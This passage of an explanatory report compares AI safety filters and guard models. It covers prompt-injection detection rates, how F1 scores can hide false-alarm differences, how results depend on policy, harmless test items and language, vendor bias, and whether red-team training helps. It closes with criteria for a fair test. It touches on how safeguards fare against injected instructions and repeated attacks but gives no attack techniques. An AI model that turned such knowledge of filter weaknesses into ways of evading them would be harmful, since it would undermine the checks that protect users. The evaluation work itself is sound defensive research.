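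Dedicated detectors did better than general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the injected instructions and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless text, while the best general model caught 69.2%. However, the general models were again prompted to judge whether the text was harmful. Injected instructions can sound harmless, so prompting the models to look for injection might have narrowed the gap.

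All of these attacks were static, so the scores say little about how each product would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

### Equal F1 scores and unequal filters

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Iris Content Guard, an open-weight guard model for reviewing logged conversations. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared it with seven open models on a benchmark that Reflection also built. Iris had an F1 of 88.8% on requests, compared with 88.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model.

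F1, which combines precision and recall, can also be written in counts:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of violations the filter catches, FP is the number of harmless items it flags, and FN is the number of violations it misses. The formula weights FP and FN equally and describes the filter at only one threshold.

The benchmark has 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 safe ones. The number of violations each model caught at its default setting can be calculated from its F1 score and the number of safe requests it wrongly flagged.

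| Requests | Iris | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful caught at the default setting | about 1,340 (91%) | about 1,291 (87%) |
| Safe flagged at the default setting | 199 (11.6%) | 148 (8.6%) |
| F1 at the default setting | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Harmful caught, at most 10% of safe flagged | 1,310 (88.6%) | 1,291 (87.3%) |
| Harmful caught, at most 5% of safe flagged | 1,162 (78.6%) | 689 (46.6%) |

A 5% limit allows 85 false flags. Getting below it required removing at least 63 of DeepSeek's false flags, which also removed about 600 correct flags. For Iris, at least 114 false flags had to be removed, and about 180 correct ones were lost with them.

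Ovalle and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models produce scores. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the researchers used the probability of that verdict as its score. This probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, as it was for the reasoning guard that Na tested. Some of the safe requests that DeepSeek flagged evidently scored as high as hundreds of real violations, so no threshold could remove those requests without also removing the violations. Iris generates no text. It learned in training to score each of 14 harm categories between 0 and 1, and its scores are spread out enough that a higher threshold removes mostly doubtful cases.

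The gap is 32 percentage points at the 5% limit but only about one point at the 10% limit. DeepSeek's ordinary verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, which is within the 10% limit, but meeting the 5% limit requires using scores it was never trained to give. On this evidence, Iris is the better choice for a team that can review only a few flags. With more reviewers, a team would see little difference in what the two models catch, although DeepSeek uses about five times as much computing power.

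The comparison also ran the general models at their highest reasoning setting, which did not always give their best results. At a lower setting, DeepSeek caught 55.1% of harmful requests within the 5% limit, and Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% instead of 66.1%. That reduces Iris's lead over its closest rival on requests from about 12 points to 8. Its lead on responses is much larger, with 93.2% caught against roughly 66% for the next best.

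Even a 5% limit on false flags is far too loose for a chatbot that blocks every request it flags, since it would allow up to 50,000 of every million harmless requests to be blocked. Reflection's benchmark has too few safe requests to show which model would do best at a limit such as 0.1%, which would allow only one false flag.

### Scores that depend on whose policy it is

A benchmark's labels follow one policy, so a product built for another policy scores lower where the two differ. Waibl and colleagues' results for each category show how much this matters. OpenAI's free endpoint caught 95% of the requests about physical harm and about harm to minors, but only 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. An entry called "analyze-text", presumably Azure's moderation service, caught 90% or more of the hate speech, sexual content and self-harm in a single run, but only 7% of the cybersecurity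 requests. ShieldGemma caught more than half of the requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but none of those about cybersecurity or privacy.

These products evidently target fewer harms than the benchmark covers, so a filter that ranks near the bottom overall might still work well for a forum that mainly needs to find hate speech.

In a second comparison, Ovalle and colleagues tried to remove such disagreements. They had DeepSeek and another general model judge each item in ten public test sets by Reflection's policy, and dropped an item if both models disagreed with its original label. This removed 16% of the items. The table compares average F1 before and after the removal for Iris and for Shieldstral, a small guard from Mistral AI that reads the policy at run time.

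| Public test sets | Iris, requests | Shieldstral, requests | Iris, responses | Shieldstral, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 81.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| After removing conflicts with Reflection's policy | 94.1% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 90.4% |

With the original labels, Shieldstral was slightly ahead on requests and clearly ahead on responses, but the filtering reversed both results. Not penalizing Iris for following the policy it was trained on is reasonable, and Shieldstral received the same policy in its prompt. But nearly nine in ten of the dropped items had a "harmful" label, so the filtering mostly removed items that a more permissive guard would have missed. A buyer whose policy is closer to the original labels should give more weight to the top row.

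### Scores that depend on the harmless items

In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model flagged none of the 300 harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues used, but it flagged 29% of the safe requests in Reflection's benchmark. The 300 requests were unambiguously benign, whereas Reflection deliberately included allowed requests that fall in a grey area.

The ranking also changed on the harder items. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89.0%. When Ovalle and colleagues limited each model to flagging 5% of safe requests, Qwen3Guard caught 43.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reasoning at length, caught 66.1%. Neither set of harmless requests resembles ordinary traffic, so neither test shows how often a filter would wrongly flag requests in everyday use.

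Small test sets also make it hard to detect differences between filters. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless items could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.3%, which is 26 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its newest classifiers on production traffic. A test of this size therefore could not distinguish a filter with Anthropic's rate from one that blocks far too much. To be 95% confident that a filter flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless items, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items without a single flag.

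The proportion of harmless items affects F1 even when a filter's error rates stay the same. Artificial Analysis compared guards on three public sets totaling 7,232 prompts and ranked them by average F1. In XSTest, 44% of the 450 prompts are unsafe. In ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of the 5,083 prompts are toxic. A filter that caught 90% of violations and flagged 5% of harmless prompts in both sets would have an F1 of 92 on XSTest and 70 on ToxicChat. An average of such scores is hard to relate to any particular product, so the separate recall and false-alarm figures that the firm also publishes are worth checking.

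Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, and several of Nvidia's Nemotron guards were in the test. The firm says it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompt it gave each model. It ran most guards in the format their developers recommend, but had to write a policy for those that need one. The policy it wrote for ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories Google advertises. The test scored the guards only on prompts, so it does not show which is best at checking answers.

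### A commercial filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Most of these tests are in English, and customers usually have to rely on the vendor's claims about how a commercial filter performs in other languages. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) audited Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for harms such as fraud, romance scams and bullying on platforms with young users. He used language models to help write test cases in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

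The vendor engaged ImproveIT Solutions for the study, and ImproveIT commissioned and paid for it. The vendor provided free access and saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors. Tuzhykov discloses all of this and publishes unflattering results, but the audit is still less independent than it would be if the vendor had not initiated it.

| Language | Cases | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
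|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% |

The filter did not miss more harm in Ukrainian or Surzhyk than in English. Its figures were higher in those two languages, but the test cases were different, so this doesn't show that it works better in them. Of the 238 translated pairs, it classified four correctly only in English and seven correctly only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were so few Surzhyk cases that the true false-positive rate for Surzhyk could be as high as 7.6%.

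The speaker affected the filter's flagging rate more than the language did. The filter flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. A platform that relies on users to report what they see would lose many of those reports. The audit did not test the service's special settings for such reports.

False alarms were concentrated in harmless messages that closely resembled harmful ones. Tuzhykov created these by taking harmful cases and removing only the harmful element, such as a request for money, while keeping most of the wording. The filter flagged 5.8% of these near-copies and none of the 133 warnings and educational texts. A test with only ordinary harmless messages would have shown no false alarms.

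Test results for a hosted filter can vary between runs and change when the vendor updates it. When Tuzhykov ran all 2,332 cases three times on the same version, the filter's decision changed at least once for 3.2% of them. The vendor also released new versions almost daily, so a buyer who reads the audit a month later will be using a different version from the one tested. On 443 cases that he submitted in the same form before and after one update, recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 3.1%.

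The audit does not compare Tuteliq with any competing filter. Tuteliq's 88.6% is not comparable to Qwen3Guard's 94.9%, because the two filters were tested on different harms and messages, under different rules for what counts as harmful.

### Test material that favours some products

Language models now write much of the material in these tests, and a filter may classify some models' writing more accurately than others'. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their benchmark, the small Ministral 3B scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. A modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspected that a model from the same family could detect traces of its style. After they had another model reword those prompts, Ministral's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

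Tuzhykov found a larger effect, though from very few cases. Tuteliq caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini, but only 19 of the 28 (68%) in a small control set he had a Qwen model write. The filter may have been trained on text in the style of the more common models, or Qwen's examples may be less obvious. Either way, a vendor that trains and tests its filter on text from one model could be measuring how well the filter recognizes that model's writing.

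Overlap between training and test data creates a similar problem. Reflection removed from its unlabelled training data items that also appeared in public test sets. This deals with exact copies, but a model trained on text from the same collection as a test set still has a general advantage. For example, Iris's training data includes data from WildGuardMix, and one of the public benchmarks in its comparison is WildGuardTest, from the same project.

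Vendors also tend to do well on tests that they design or publish. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems, comes from a vendor whose own products rank at the top of most categories. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company trains its filter for the harms it considers important and then tests for the same harms.

### Whether red-team training gives an advantage

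Gray Swan promotes Cygnal by citing the fresh attacks it gets from its red-teaming competitions. Testing that claim requires attacks that someone else collected, and no published comparison of Cygnal with its rivals on such attacks appears to exist. Waibl and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, and Ovalle and colleagues did not include Cygnal in their comparisons. They also left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which have faced more documented red teaming than any of the products here, because Anthropic does not offer them as a separate filter for other companies' systems.

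IBM's Granite Guardian provides some indirect evidence. IBM Research reports that versions of it hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and credits much of this to training data that includes labels from people of varied backgrounds and material from internal red teaming. Since the benchmark's builders do not sell guards, the ranking is stronger evidence than one on IBM's own test. But it doesn't show which part of the data helped, and the 40 datasets in GuardBench predate the current generation of guards.

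In the 2026 test by Waibl and colleagues, Granite Guardian caught 93.1% of plainly harmful requests, significantly fewer than Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 caught only 70.4%, even though the first Llama Guard and Granite Guardian both started from Anthropic's red-team collection. Training on such data therefore does not guarantee a good filter, although Meta may have changed its training data since the first version. The researchers tested each specialized product only on its main purpose, so they did not run the jailbreaks on these three guards, and the results do not show how well they handle disguised attacks.

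Evidence from within single projects is stronger but narrower. The retrained classifiers at Facebook and Sangfor did better on new attacks, but those attacks came from the same process as the training data or used techniques already in it. These results support the claim that red-team data helps against similar attacks, but not that it makes one vendor's product better than another's on unfamiliar ones.

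A vendor could fairly easily test whether red-team findings make its filter more robust. It would train two copies of the same model, one on the findings and one on an equal amount of other labelled data, and have a separate team attack both. If the copy trained on the findings blocked more attacks at the same false-positive rate, the difference would be due to the findings.

### Elements of a fair test

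The tests above suggest what a company should look for in a published comparison, or do when it runs its own:

1. **One policy.** Every system that can read a policy receives the same one. Products with fixed categories compete only on the categories they cover, and the results appear category by category.
2. **Material from outside.** No vendor in the comparison wrote the test items, and more than one language model or group of people did. The testers search for overlap with known training sets, including reworded copies.
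3. **Two kinds of harmless items.** A large sample of the product's ordinary traffic measures how many users the filter would disturb. Near-copies of violations measure whether it understands the policy. The testers report the two rates separately.
4. **Equal false alarms.** The testers set each threshold on one part of the data so that every system flags the same share of harmless traffic, then compare recall on the rest. They use several limits, since a single one can favour a particular product. Saha warns that many people leave decision models at the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.
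5. **A fair chance for general models.** Each one gets the instruction and reasoning setting that suit it best on separate data. The report names the exact version of every system.
6. **Realistic time and cost.** The testers measure both at the product's own volume of traffic, and they treat network delay the same way for every system.
7. **Repetition.** They run each item several times and publish the uncertainty, so that readers can tell a real lead from chance.
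8. **New attacks on every system.** Red-teamers get the same time, pay and information for each product and can respond when it blocks them. This is the most expensive part, and none of the comparisons described here included it.
9. **Disclosure.** The report names whoever paid for the test, supplied the products or saw the results early. Outsiders can inspect enough of the items to check the labels, while the rest stay private so that vendors cannot train on them.
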